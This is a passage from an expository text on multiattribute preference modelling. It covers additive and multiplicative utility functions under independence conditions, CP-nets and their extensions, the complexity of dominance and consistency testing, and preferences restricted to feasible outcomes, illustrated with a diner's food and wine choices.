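
Now suppose that the meal's price is a third attribute, that the guest ranks food and wine as in the table at every price, and that all three attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Suppose also that some discount exactly makes up for getting simple food instead of good food.

1. Good food at full price is as good as simple food at the discounted price. Trade-offs between food and price do not depend on the wine, so this is true with every wine.
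2. With simple wine, then, discounted simple food is as good as full-price good food, which beats full-price simple food with good wine (3 against 2). So the discount is worth more than an upgrade from simple to good wine. Trade-offs between wine and price do not depend on the food, so this is true with every grade of food.
3. Good food with excellent wine at full price is as good as simple food with excellent wine at a discount, by step 1. That beats excellent food with simple wine at a discount (5 against 4), which in turn beats excellent food with good wine at full price, by step 2.

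It follows that good food with excellent wine is preferred to excellent food with good wine, but the table ranks them in the opposite order. So someone with the preferences in the table cannot satisfy mutual independence once price is included. Price gives a common measure for upgrades in food and in wine, and independence requires that measure to give consistent results.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved the general theorem in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Wakker (1988) restates and slightly strengthens it in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. Additive value functions exist, and are continuous, if the following conditions hold:

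- The outcomes are the full product of attributes, and the values of each attribute form a continuum without gaps, as prices and distances do.
- The preference order is complete, transitive and continuous, where continuity means roughly that if one outcome is strictly better than another, it stays better after small enough changes to either.
- At least three attributes matter, in the sense that changing them sometimes makes an outcome better or worse.
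- When two outcomes share the value of an attribute, replacing that shared value with another never changes which outcome is preferred.

The last condition implies mutual preferential independence because we can replace shared values one at a time. When exactly two attributes matter, we must also assume double cancellation or its version for ties, the Thomsen condition. In either case, the functions are unique except for the choice of a zero point for each attribute and a common unit.

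Debreu's proof relies on a geometrical result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a more practical construction, using the example of a consultant choosing an office. For this consultant, a 20-minute commute with 70% of clients nearby is as good as a 25-minute commute with 78%, and 20 minutes with 78% is as good as 25 minutes with 88%. The increases from 70% to 78% and from 78% to 88% each make up for the same five extra minutes, so the value function for clients must rise by the same amount over both. Repeating the question produces a scale with equal steps, much as laying copies of a rod end to end measures a length. The method needs exact matches, which is why the theorem requires values without gaps. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows how far one can relax this requirement. At least three attributes must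 allow exact matches if independence is the only other condition, and at least two must if the Thomsen condition is added.

These arguments also require preferences over the full product, meaning every combination of attribute values. Step 3 above uses a discounted meal of excellent food and simple wine, so the argument fails if the restaurant never discounts excellent food. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that comparable theorems for incomplete products are hard to obtain. The philosopher John Broome also warns, in *The Separability Theorems* (2017), that the published proofs depend on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts. Economists sometimes simply assume that preferences cover every combination. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) treats a trader's dealings with each partner as attributes alongside the goods the trader consumes. To get an additive function, it defines the trader's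 preferences even over combinations in which the goods consumed do not match the goods traded.

Checking mutual independence directly for ten attributes means checking 1,022 sets, not counting the empty set and the full one. W. M. Gorman found a shortcut in 1968, which Keeney (1976) describes in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*. Suppose two sets of attributes overlap, neither contains the other, and each is preferentially independent of the attributes outside it. Then their union, their intersection, the part of each set outside the other, and those two parts combined are each preferentially independent of the remaining attributes too. For example, if food and wine are jointly independent of price, and wine and price are jointly independent of food, then each attribute alone is independent of the other two, and food and price are jointly independent of wine. For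 ten attributes, checking nine overlapping pairs is enough: the first and second, the second and third, and so on. The theorem requires a strict form of independence, and *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where it fails under a looser one.

### Preferences over gambles

Taking a logarithm preserved the ranking of bundles in Bergstrom's example, but it can change a ranking of gambles. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person ranks gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Taking the logarithm of each utility can change which gamble has the higher average, so for gambles it matters whether the utility function itself is a sum or a product.

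In *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, Keeney (1971) introduced a condition for choices between gambles that is stronger than preferential independence. A set of attributes is utility independent of the others if the ranking of gambles over its values, with the others held fixed, is the same whatever those fixed values are. Utility independence implies preferential independence, because a certain outcome is a gamble with one possible result, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a guest might always prefer better wine, yet choose an even chance of simple or excellent wine over a guaranteed good wine when the food is excellent, and refuse that gamble when the food is simple.

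In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) gives two conditions that together restrict the utility function to one of two forms when there are at least three attributes. Some attribute must be utility independent of all the others, and each pair containing that attribute must be preferentially independent of the rest. With two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other. Let u and each one-attribute function uᵢ run from 0 for the worst value to 1 for the best. The utility function is then either additive,

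u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ),

or multiplicative,

1 + ku(x) = (1 + kk₁u₁(x₁)) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ(xₙ)).

Each scaling constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best and everything else at its worst. If the kᵢ add up to 1, the function is additive. If they do not, it is multiplicative, and we find k by solving 1 + k = (1 + kk₁) × … × (1 + kkₙ). For two attributes both cases fit into one formula:

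u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

*Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty in Phase I–II Oncology Dose Finding Trials* (2026) uses this formula to weigh how well a cancer drug works against how toxic it is. In a simplified version, a treatment either works or fails, and it may or may not cause serious side effects. Let k₁ be the utility of a treatment that works with side effects, and k₂ the utility of one that fails without them. Gamble A gives an even chance of the best outcome (works, no side effects) or the worst (fails, side effects). Gamble B gives an even chance of the two mixed outcomes. In both gambles, the treatment works half the time and causes side effects half the time.

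| k₁ | k₂ | 1 − k₁ − k₂ | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

All three patients rank the four certain outcomes in the same order but differ in their attitudes to the gambles. The first patient, whose utility is additive, cares only about the separate chances of success and of side effects. The second chooses A because success adds more value when there are no side effects. The third chooses B, mostly to avoid having everything go wrong. The oncology paper proposes a positive interaction, as in the second row.

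That paper explains utility independence as meaning that preferences over efficacy do not depend on the level of toxicity, and vice versa. To justify the formula, this independence must hold for gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. The guest choosing among nine meals satisfies it for guaranteed outcomes, but the formula cannot reproduce that guest's ranking, because even its multiplicative version becomes a sum once we take logarithms.

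### What independence saves and what it assumes

With ten two-valued attributes and no independence, we would need 1,022 utilities after fixing the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. Keeney's two forms need only n one-attribute functions and n scaling constants. The function for a two-valued attribute takes only the values 0 and 1, so ten constants are enough.

Much of this saving comes from the independence of pairs. Keeney describes an early experiment in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it would be to land with different cloud ceilings, visibility and amounts of remaining fuel. Their more general formula needed eight constants for three attributes, one for each combination of best and worst values, so ten attributes would need 1,024. Each pilot also chose the safer situation in each of forty pairs of situations, and Yntema and Klem judged that the formula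 predicted these choices satisfactorily.

The questions also become easier. The method in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) requires only as many assumptions as there are attributes, and each assumption concerns either a trade-off between two attributes or gambles over one. Keeney applied the method to a six-attribute decision about Mexico City's airport and, in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), to ten objectives of a consulting firm.

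Each of these assumptions covers many cases, however. If trade-offs between two attributes do not depend on eight others with two values each, they must be the same in all 256 settings of the eight. An analyst will ask about a few settings and assume the trade-offs are the same in the rest. Keeney accepts this, and argues that the simple forms may be good approximations even where independence doesn't hold exactly.

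*Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* reports a Japanese survey for the Health Utilities Index, which describes a person's health by eight attributes. To check the approximation, the researchers compared scores from the multiplicative formula with directly measured utilities for 53 health states. The intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.742, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.592 to 0.843. That is fairly close, but not close enough for the formula to replace asking people about a particular state when that state matters. The disagreement could come from interactions that the formula misses or from noise in the direct measurements.

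Even when independence holds, an analyst can easily ask the wrong questions. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common and critical mistake to set weights by asking which attribute is more "important". The weight on price depends on the range of prices. It will be small if all the meals cost about the same and large if some cost ten times as much as others. Dyer and Smith (2022), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, think that many analysts also overlook their assumptions about strength of preference. An analyst might ask whether going from simple to good wine is as big an improvement as going from good to excellent. Debreu's theorem does not cover answers to that question. Two steps on its scale are equal when the person would give up the same amount of some other attribute for each. To treat those steps as equal improvements, the analyst must also assume that they feel equally large.

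The consultant's matching questions avoid this problem, but Bouyssou and Pirlot say that analysts seldom use them. The questions require exact judgements of indifference, often about imaginary options, and an error in one answer affects later ones. In an alternative called UTA, people rank a few options they know well, and the analyst then uses linear programming to look for additive values that fit the ranking. Researchers are still working on indifference questions. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* examines whether answers to such questions can reveal two people's separate value functions when nobody records who gave which answer.

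### Weaker forms of independence

For preferences like the diner's, we need to weaken the condition itself. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, allow the ranking of one attribute's values to reverse when another attribute changes, as the diner's ranking of wines does. Their more general formula contains products of the one-attribute utilities. Let f be 1 for fish and 0 for meat, and let w be 1 for white and 0 for red. Then

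u = 0.4 + 0.3f − 0.4w + 0.7fw

gives the four dinners utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, in the right order. But it takes four constants to describe four dinners, so here the formula saves nothing. It becomes useful when attributes have many values, because one curve for each attribute, reversed where necessary, can then replace a large table.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) weakens independence in a different way, by letting the value of each attribute depend on the attributes it directly affects. Its example is a patient taking an antibiotic, which affects symptom relief and adverse reactions. Both of these affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare, and the length of stay also affects welfare. The procedure starts with the value of welfare, followed by length of stay given welfare, then symptom relief and adverse reactions each given length of stay and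 welfare, and finally the antibiotic given symptom relief and adverse reactions. The total value is the sum of these values. If each of the five attributes has two levels, this takes 30 numbers for 32 outcomes, compared with ten for a fully additive function before any rescaling. The reduction is larger when there are many attributes and each directly affects only a few others.

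## How does a CP-net turn such statements into a ranking?

The diner's taste in wine depends on the main course, so separate scores for food and wine cannot reproduce it. A CP-net handles such cases without numbers. For each attribute, Boutilier and colleagues ask the user which other attributes affect the preference among its values, and what that preference is in each case. "White with fish, red with meat" is a complete answer for wine, and people can give such answers without training in decision analysis.

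### The graph, the tables and the rankings that fit them

An attribute's parents are the attributes that affect the preference over its values. A CP-net is a graph with a node for each attribute and an arrow to each attribute from each of its parents. Each attribute also has a conditional preference table, with one row for each combination of its parents' values. Each row ranks the attribute's own values from best to worst. The arrows represent whatever dependencies a person's preferences have, not causes. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* contrasts graphs of this kind with causal graphs on this point.

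The diner's net has a single arrow, from main course to wine, and three rows:

| Attribute | Value of parent | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | no parent | fish ≻ meat |
| Wine | fish | white ≻ red |
| Wine | meat | red ≻ white |

Each row is a ceteris paribus preference. Take an attribute X, and let u be a combination of values for its parents. If the row for u places x above x′, a ranking of the outcomes satisfies that row when

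(x, u, y) ≻ (x′, u, y) for every combination y of values of the remaining attributes.

A ranking satisfies the net if it satisfies every row of every table. By naming X's parents, the user also claims that X is preferentially independent of all the other attributes once the parents' values are fixed.

This saves a lot of work if most attributes have few parents. When ten two-valued attributes have at most one parent each and the arrows form no cycle, 19 rows are enough to cover all 1,024 outcomes. The saving disappears if the preference for one attribute depends on all nine others, because its table then needs 512 rows.

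### Ranking the dinners flip by flip

A worsening flip changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks lower, given the current values of its parents, and leaves all other attributes as they were. Starting from the best dinner, we can reach all the others:

1. Fish with white becomes fish with red, which is worse by the wine row for fish.
2. Fish with red becomes meat with red, which is worse by the main-course row.
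3. Meat with red becomes meat with white, which is worse by the wine row for meat.

The resulting ranking is fish with white ≻ fish with red ≻ meat with red ≻ meat with white. This is the only one of the 24 possible strict rankings of the four dinners that satisfies the net. The diner gave three short statements and never had to rank the complete dinners.

Outcome A dominates outcome B if a chain of worsening flips leads from A to B. For nets without cycles, Boutilier and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when every ranking that satisfies the net places A above B. If there is such a chain, each flip leads to a lower outcome in every such ranking, so A is above B by transitivity. Conversely, if no chain leads from A to B, we can list all the outcomes in an order that respects every flip and still places B above A. That list satisfies the net, so the net does not imply that A is better.

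### Why the main course counts for more

Fish with the wrong wine ranks above meat with the right one, even though the diner never said that food matters more than wine. Boutilier and colleagues find this somewhat surprising and show that, in general, violating the preference over a parent is worse than violating the preference over one of its children.

The main course takes priority over the wine because its row compares dishes with the wine held fixed. "Fish over meat, all else equal" must be true even when both dinners come with red wine, so fish with the wrong wine must rank above meat with the right one.

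Some people who say they prefer fish may mean only that they prefer fish with white wine to meat with red. They might rank the dinners like this, from best to worst: fish with white, meat with red, fish with red, meat with white. They would be wrong to enter "fish over meat" in the table, because with red wine they would rather have meat. To fill in the table correctly, an interviewer should ask which main course the person would choose if the wine were already open.

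Indifference causes more trouble. "I don't mind whether we have fish or meat, but I like white with fish and red with meat" sounds perfectly reasonable. Boutilier and colleagues show that statements with this structure contradict each other when we read them as a CP-net. If the guest is indifferent between fish and meat whenever the wine is the same, then

fish with white ≻ fish with red ∼ meat with red ≻ meat with white ∼ fish with white,

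and fish with white is better than itself. The guest presumably meant to be indifferent between the two well-matched dinners, but the net compares dinners that share a wine.

### Finding the best outcome

To find the best outcome, we go through the attributes, parents before children, and assign each the value that is best given the choices already made. For the diner, this means choosing fish, then white wine. Boutilier and colleagues call this procedure a forward sweep. It also works when some values are fixed in advance. If only red wine is left, the sweep selects fish and keeps the red.

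To show that the sweep is correct, we can start from any other outcome with the same fixed values and go through the attributes in the same order, changing each one that isn't fixed to its best value given its parents. Each step either improves the outcome or leaves it unchanged, and we always end at the outcome the sweep selects. This argument works for fixed values, but not for rules that exclude a combination, such as "no white wine with fish".

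Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that used the sweep to display medical records. In their example, a record has six components, including a CT scan, X-rays and a doctor's notes, which can be displayed in 432 ways. The doctor who writes the record specifies a CP-net for the display. By default, the program hides the CT scan and shows the latest X-ray with its regions marked. If a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and repeats the sweep, which now selects the plain X-ray and a summary of the notes. Each update takes at most six choices, however many displays are possible.

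A similar idea shows that every acyclic net (one whose arrows form no cycle) is consistent, meaning that at least one ranking satisfies it. We pick an attribute without parents and rank all outcomes by it, so that every fish dinner comes before every meat dinner. Within each group, we pick another attribute whose parents already have values, and we continue until each group contains a single outcome. The result satisfies every row, but it usually includes preferences the user did not state, because attributes chosen early override all the later ones.

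### Outcomes that no chain connects

The dinner net is unusual in ranking everything. Suppose that the restaurant adds a choice of dessert, and that the diner prefers fruit after white wine and cheese after red. The graph is now a line from main course to wine to dessert, and the net ranks the eight meals as follows:

| Place | Meal |
|---|---|
| 1 | fish, white, fruit |
| 2 | fish, white, cheese |
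| 3 | fish, red, cheese |
| 4 | fish, red, fruit; meat, red, cheese (neither dominates the other) |
| 5 | meat, red, fruit |
| 6 | meat, white, fruit |
| 7 | meat, white, cheese |

From fish with red and fruit, the only worsening flip is to meat, because changing the wine or the dessert would improve the meal. That flip leads to meat with red and fruit. Further worsening flips cannot lead from there to meat with red and cheese, which ranks higher. No worsening flip turns meat into fish, so there is no chain in the other direction either.

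A meal of fish, red wine and fruit has the less preferred wine for fish and the less preferred dessert for red wine. A meal of meat, red wine and cheese has only the less preferred main course. The main course outweighs the wine alone and the dessert alone, but we can't tell from the diner's statements whether it outweighs both together.

Conditional preferences leave fewer pairs unranked than unconditional ones. The net above leaves one of the 28 pairs of meals unranked. If the diner preferred fruit whatever the wine, six pairs would be unranked, and if white were also better whatever the food, nine would be. In a net with no arrows, an outcome dominates only those that are worse in some attributes and better in none. With ten two-valued attributes, such a net ranks 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or about 11%.

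Chains can also take detours. Fish with white and cheese dominates meat with white and fruit, and both meals have white wine. But fruit is worse than cheese only after red, so every chain between them has to pass through red:

fish, white, cheese ≻ fish, red, cheese ≻ fish, red, fruit ≻ meat, red, fruit ≻ meat, white, fruit.

The wine changes from white to red and back to white. Comparing only the white-wine meals would not prove that the first is better than the last.

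### How hard is it to compare two outcomes?

Detours make dominance hard to test. For two-valued attributes, Boutilier and colleagues give a limit on how often each attribute can change in a chain with no wasted steps. An attribute without children changes at most once. A parent changes at most one more time than its children change in total. In the three-attribute net, the limits are one change for dessert, two for wine and three for main course.

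When ten attributes form a single line, these limits add up to 55 flips, which a computer can easily handle. But if each attribute depends on all the earlier ones, the limits double at every step, from 1 to 512, for a total of 1,023. Chains may never need to be that long, but the limits no longer guarantee short ones.

The structure of the graph therefore has a large effect on how hard dominance is to test. The following results are for two-valued attributes, and those for acyclic nets also assume a limit on the number of parents:

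| Structure of the net | Difficulty of testing dominance |
|---|---|
| Tree | time proportional to the number of attributes |
| No loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems. Most of the results for acyclic nets come from Boutilier and colleagues, whose method for trees took quadratic time. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) reduced this to linear time. Boutilier and colleagues left open whether dominance in acyclic nets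 with many paths between attributes is NP-complete or harder.

Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, settled the general case by comparing flips with planning. A planning problem is to find actions that lead from a starting state to a goal, where each action has preconditions. An improving flip, the reverse of a worsening one, is like an action that changes one attribute and has the values of that attribute's parents as its precondition. Boutilier and colleagues had already used this similarity to turn dominance questions into planning problems. Goldsmith and colleagues did the reverse, turning planning problems, which were known to be PSPACE-complete, into dominance questions. Because a planning action may change several things at once, they split each action into single flips and added attributes to record which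 action is in progress.

A program can often avoid the hard question. A shop listing products for a customer, for example, only needs an order that does not contradict the customer's net. To order two products, the program compares them on each attribute where they differ but all the attribute's ancestors (parents, parents' parents and so on) have the same values. If one product has the better value on all of these attributes, it can go first. If they conflict, either order is allowed. Boutilier and colleagues show that sorting m products with n attributes this way takes on the order of nm² steps. For the two unranked meals above, the program would compare only the main course, so the fish would go first. The customer might still prefer the meat, so the list is not a reliable record of the customer's preferences.

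A program that does need to test dominance can save time by narrowing the search. In *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets*, Laing, Thwaites and Gosling (2017) calculate a number for each outcome, consistent with the net's preferences, in effect building a utility function from all-else-equal statements. Each step in a worsening chain lowers the number, so the search can abandon any path that falls below the target's number. In their experiments, this worked better than earlier ways of speeding up the search. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) instead divides a question about an acyclic net into questions about smaller nets, and can sometimes answer it with a single check.

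### Adding trade-offs

The diner may well know which of the two unranked meals is better, but cannot say so in a CP-net. Its tables rank the values of one attribute while everything else stays fixed. They cannot express a trade-off, such as accepting a worse dessert to get a better main course, or a preference that holds while other attributes vary.

TCP-nets, which Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony described in 2006, add statements that one attribute is more important than another. If the main course is more important than dessert, a meal with fish beats a meal with meat and the same wine, whatever the desserts. Importance can also depend on a third attribute. A traveller might care more about the departure time than the airline on business trips, but more about the airline on holiday.

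Nic Wilson's more general language, known as CP-theories, attaches importance to individual preferences. Rauer, Basu and Honavar (2025), in *Checking Consistency of CP-Theory Preferences in Polynomial Time*, write its statements in the form

ρ : X = x ≻ X = x′ [Ω].

This means that when condition ρ holds, an outcome with x is better than one with x′ even if they differ on the attributes in the set Ω, as long as they agree on everything else. If Ω is empty, the statement is an ordinary row of a CP-net. If Ω contains every other attribute and there is no condition, the statement has the every-outcome reading, on which any fish dinner is better than any meat dinner.

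The statement "fish ≻ meat [dessert]" means that the diner prefers fish to meat when the wine is the same, whatever dessert comes with each. It therefore ranks fish with red and fruit above meat with red and cheese, the only two of the eight meals that had not yet been ranked against each other. Statements of this kind can still contradict each other, as they could under the every-outcome reading. For example, "fish ≻ meat [wine]" contradicts "white ≻ red [main course]".

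UCP-nets, which date from 2001, put numbers in the tables instead. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the numbers from the rows that apply to it. For the four dinners, we could use these:

| Attribute | Value of parent | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | no parent | fish 0.7, meat 0 |
| Wine | fish | white 0.3, red 0 |
| Wine | meat | red 0.4, white 0 |

The totals are 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, in the diner's order. Comparing any two outcomes now takes only addition, and the numbers determine the trade-offs. But the user has to supply those numbers, which CP-nets were meant to make unnecessary. The numbers must also preserve the priority of parents over children. If fish were worth only 0.2, fish with red would score 0.2 and meat with red 0.4, so "fish over meat, all else equal" would be false.

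### When the statements conflict

An acyclic CP-net is always consistent, but some reasonable preferences do not fit one. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat given red wine and fish given white, and who also prefers red wine given meat and white given fish. Each attribute is a parent of the other, so the graph has a cycle. These preferences are consistent, since both matched dinners are better than both mismatched ones, but no acyclic net over main course and wine expresses them. Of the 24 strict rankings of the four dinners, 16 satisfy some acyclic net and eight satisfy only a cyclic one.

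Boutilier and colleagues accept that cyclic preferences exist, but report that they found it difficult to find intuitively reasonable examples in many domains. They suggest merging the attributes in a cycle into one, such as a "meal" attribute with four values. This always removes the cycle but makes the table larger. We can't infer from the eight rankings out of 24 how many people need a cyclic net, because people's preferences are not spread evenly over the possible rankings.

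Other cyclic nets are contradictory. For example, one dinner host may want white wine with fish and red with meat, while the other wants meat if the wine is white and fish if it is red. If we combine their statements, fish with white is better than fish with red, which is better than meat with red, which is better than meat with white, which is better than fish with white. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that detecting such contradictions is in general PSPACE-complete, as is testing dominance.

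Recent work looks for quicker tests that cover many practical cases. Most of these tests rely on a search tree, which ranks outcomes somewhat as a dictionary orders words. The tree sorts them first by one attribute, then each group by another, and different branches may use the remaining attributes in different orders. If some tree agrees with all the statements, they are consistent. Such trees also make other questions easy to answer. *An extended Knowledge Compilation Map* (2021) explains how to count the outcomes that are better than a given one in a lexicographic tree, which sorts outcomes in the same way. If the tree uses main course, then wine, then dessert, five meals are better than meat with red wine and fruit: four with fish, none with meat and a better wine, and one with the same main course and wine but a better dessert.

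Rauer, Basu and Honavar found a condition that guarantees a tree and that a computer can check in polynomial time when every attribute has two values. They draw a graph of which attributes depend on which, but ignore a dependence if the conditions mention only one value of the parent attribute. For example, the statements "with white wine, fish is better than meat" and "with meat, white is better than red" make each attribute depend on the other. But the only wine mentioned as a condition is white, and the only dish is meat, so they ignore both dependences. This leaves no cycle, so the statements meet the condition.

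Rauer and Basu (2026), in *On Sufficient Conditions for Consistency Checking in CP-theory Preferences*, worked out exactly when a tree exists, a question that had been open for more than a decade. A tree exists exactly when, whatever values some of the attributes already have, at least one of the others can come next. An attribute can come next if the statements about it that could still apply do not conflict and no other attribute still without a value is more important. Checking this is coNP-complete, so a failure has a short proof but a success may not. Goldsmith and colleagues' diner fails the test despite having consistent preferences, because neither main course nor wine can come first. Rauer and Basu handle such cases with trees that can sort by several attributes at once, much like merging them into one.

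They also give a fast substitute for testing dominance, which is to check whether one outcome ranks above another in every tree that agrees with the statements. If it does not, the first outcome certainly does not dominate the second, but an outcome can rank above another in every tree without dominating it. In the net with desserts, the main course has to come first in any tree, so every tree places fish with red and fruit above meat with red and cheese, although neither dominates the other. A program can therefore use the check to rule out dominance, but it should not treat a positive result as something the user has said.

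If a set of statements is contradictory, some of the preferences have to be given up. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, give the example of a new airport, which business travellers want near the city centre and residents want far away. They consider two aims: dropping as few statements as possible, and losing as few comparisons between outcomes as possible. Both problems are NP-complete even given the complete graph of flips, which grows exponentially with the number of attributes. In tests on artificially generated preferences, dropping the fewest statements was a good compromise between the two aims.

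### Which outcomes the tables compare

Every row of a CP-net compares outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute. With ten two-valued attributes, there are 5,120 such pairs, just under 1% of the total, and the other pairs can be ranked only through chains of these comparisons. So the choice of attributes determines which outcomes the user compares directly. A row can compare fish and white wine with meat and red wine if the attributes are main course and suitability, but not if they are main course and wine, because then both attributes differ. Wilson's statements allow several attributes to change at once, but they also depend on the user's initial list of attributes.

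The choice of attributes also affects how we measure disagreement between people. Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, study how to merge several people's nets into one. They measure disagreement between two nets by counting the swaps (pairs of outcomes that differ in a single attribute) that the nets rank differently. The best merged net can be exponentially large, so they look for a good approximation. If every attribute has at most one parent, they can choose the best submitted table for each attribute separately, and the total disagreement is at most a third higher than the minimum.

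This measure ignores disagreements about pairs that differ in more than one attribute. Two guests might both prefer fish to meat and white wine to red, all else equal. If only fish with red and meat with white are left, the guest who cares more about the food will order the fish, and the one who cares more about the wine will order the meat. Their measured disagreement is still zero because their CP-nets are identical.

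## What if some combinations are impossible?

Each row of a CP-net compares outcomes that differ in one attribute, but a problem may contain no such outcomes. Doyle and Wellman give the example of a group of five people described by height and weight, in which a person is short exactly when that person is fat:

| | Thin | Trim | Fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | one person | one person | nobody |
| Medium | one person | one person | nobody |
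| Short | nobody | nobody | one person |

Suppose someone ranking these people says "taller is better" and "thinner is better", all else equal. Among the four people in the upper left of the table, the two statements put the tall, thin person first and the medium, trim person last. They don't rank the short, fat person against anyone, because nobody else has the same height or the same weight. Of the 120 strict rankings of the five people, ten fit the statements, and two of those ten put the short, fat person first.

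That is surely not what the speaker meant. Doyle and Wellman's remedy is to add fictitious individuals until there are enough for transitivity to work. Here, adding one short, trim person is enough. "Taller is better" places the medium, trim person above this newcomer, and "thinner is better" places the newcomer above the short, fat person. The short, fat person now comes last, which leaves two of the ten rankings. Only the comparisons with the fictitious person rule out the other eight.

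### Leaving impossible outcomes out

Alternatively, we can compare only outcomes that can occur. Doyle and colleagues argue that we should not require preferences over outcomes that a planner's knowledge or construction rules out. Let r be the set of possible outcomes. In Doyle and Wellman's later version, "p over q in r" means that "p over q" holds, by their definition, when we compare only outcomes in r. What counts as "all else equal" does not change, so if "fish over meat" held the wine fixed before some dinners became unavailable, it still holds the wine fixed afterward.

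A weak preference still holds when some outcomes are ruled out. If p is weakly preferred to q, all else equal, in a set of outcomes r, then the same is true in any subset of r, because every comparison in the subset was already a comparison in r. A strict preference, however, can become indifference. Suppose a guest prefers fish to meat with white wine but is indifferent between them with red. All else equal, the guest strictly prefers fish to meat. If the white wine runs out, the guest is indifferent between them.

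If we remove enough outcomes, no comparable pairs are left. Doyle and Wellman prove that p is over q in r whenever p or q is true of no outcome in r. The statement is also true when both properties occur but never in comparable outcomes. Among the five real people, "tall over short" and "short over tall" are both true, because no tall person has the same weight as a short one. A program would be wrong to treat such a statement as information about the user's tastes, and it can avoid this by checking that at least one comparable pair exists.

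Removing outcomes can also create preferences. Doyle and colleagues describe someone who would rather stay out of the rain, prefers a raincoat when standing in it, and prefers no raincoat otherwise. This person has no general preference about raincoats, but acquires one if every possible outcome involves rain. They prove that whenever "p over q" fails, q is strictly over p in some smaller set of outcomes. To prove this, they take a pair of outcomes that makes "p over q" fail and discard the rest. For example, the diner has no general preference for white wine because they prefer red with meat. If the only dinners left are meat with red and meat with white, the diner prefers red, all else equal.

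Restricting the outcomes is different from adding a condition to the sentence. Suppose a restaurant serves coffee, brandy or both with every meal. "Fish over meat", restricted to these meals, compares only meals with the same drinks, whereas "fish with coffee or brandy over meat with coffee or brandy" compares meals even if their drinks differ. Doyle and colleagues show that the sentence with the added condition implies the restricted preference if the condition concerns separate matters, but that the reverse does not hold.

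### Two ways to rank a short menu

The same problem is more acute for CP-nets, because they rank most pairs of outcomes through chains. The diner's net ranks the four dinners in a single chain, from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, meat with red, meat with white. Now suppose a restaurant sells only fish with white and meat with red. The chain between them runs through fish with red, which is not on the menu. Is fish with white still better than meat with red?

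In *Preference-based Constrained Optimization with CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2003) call an outcome optimal if it is feasible, meaning that the constraints allow it, and no other feasible outcome dominates it in the original net. The constraints limit which outcomes we may choose, but the chain of improvements from one outcome to another can still pass through infeasible ones. Fish with white therefore dominates meat with red, and it is the only optimal dinner.

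In *Constrained CP-nets*, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues require every outcome in the chain to be feasible. No chain then connects the two dinners, so neither dominates the other and both are optimal. They illustrate the difference with a net that has the same structure as the diner's and a constraint that removes only the second-best outcome. For the diner, this would rule out fish with red but leave meat with white. Fish with white and meat with red are each one flip from meat with white and still dominate it, but neither dominates the other. There are again two optimal dinners, where Boutilier and colleagues have one.

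The disagreement is about when to discard the impossible outcomes. Boutilier and colleagues first work out everything that follows from the user's statements and then discard the impossible outcomes, as Doyle and Wellman do with their fictitious person. Prestwich and colleagues discard them first and then work out what follows from the remaining comparisons.

With feasible chains, the ranking of two dinners can depend on whether a third is available. Fish with white ranks above meat with red if fish with red is on the menu, but the two are unranked if it is not. Feasible chains can even fail to rank a dinner above one that is worse in both respects. For the guest who prefers fish to meat whatever the wine, and white to red whatever the food, they do not rank fish with white above meat with red in the two-dish restaurant. The problem grows with the number of attributes. If ten two-valued attributes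 come in five pairs, and the two attributes in each pair must match, there are 32 feasible outcomes. Any two of them differ in at least two attributes, so no single flip leads from one to another. All 32 are therefore optimal, including one that has the worse value of every attribute.

The original definition compares feasible outcomes only with one another, so as long as a net has no cycles and something is feasible, some feasible outcome is always undominated. If the kitchen can't serve white wine with fish, for example, fish with red becomes the diner's best dinner on either definition. A reason Prestwich and colleagues give for preferring their definition is therefore mistaken. They say that if a net ranks three outcomes and the constraints remove the best one, the original definition leaves no feasible outcome optimal.

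Their case is better for nets with cycles. They describe a traveller to Australia choosing an airline and a cabin:

- on British Airways, the traveller prefers business to economy, for the leg room;
- on Singapore Airlines, economy to business, to save money;
- in economy, British Airways to Singapore, for the air miles;
- in business, Singapore to British Airways, for the service.

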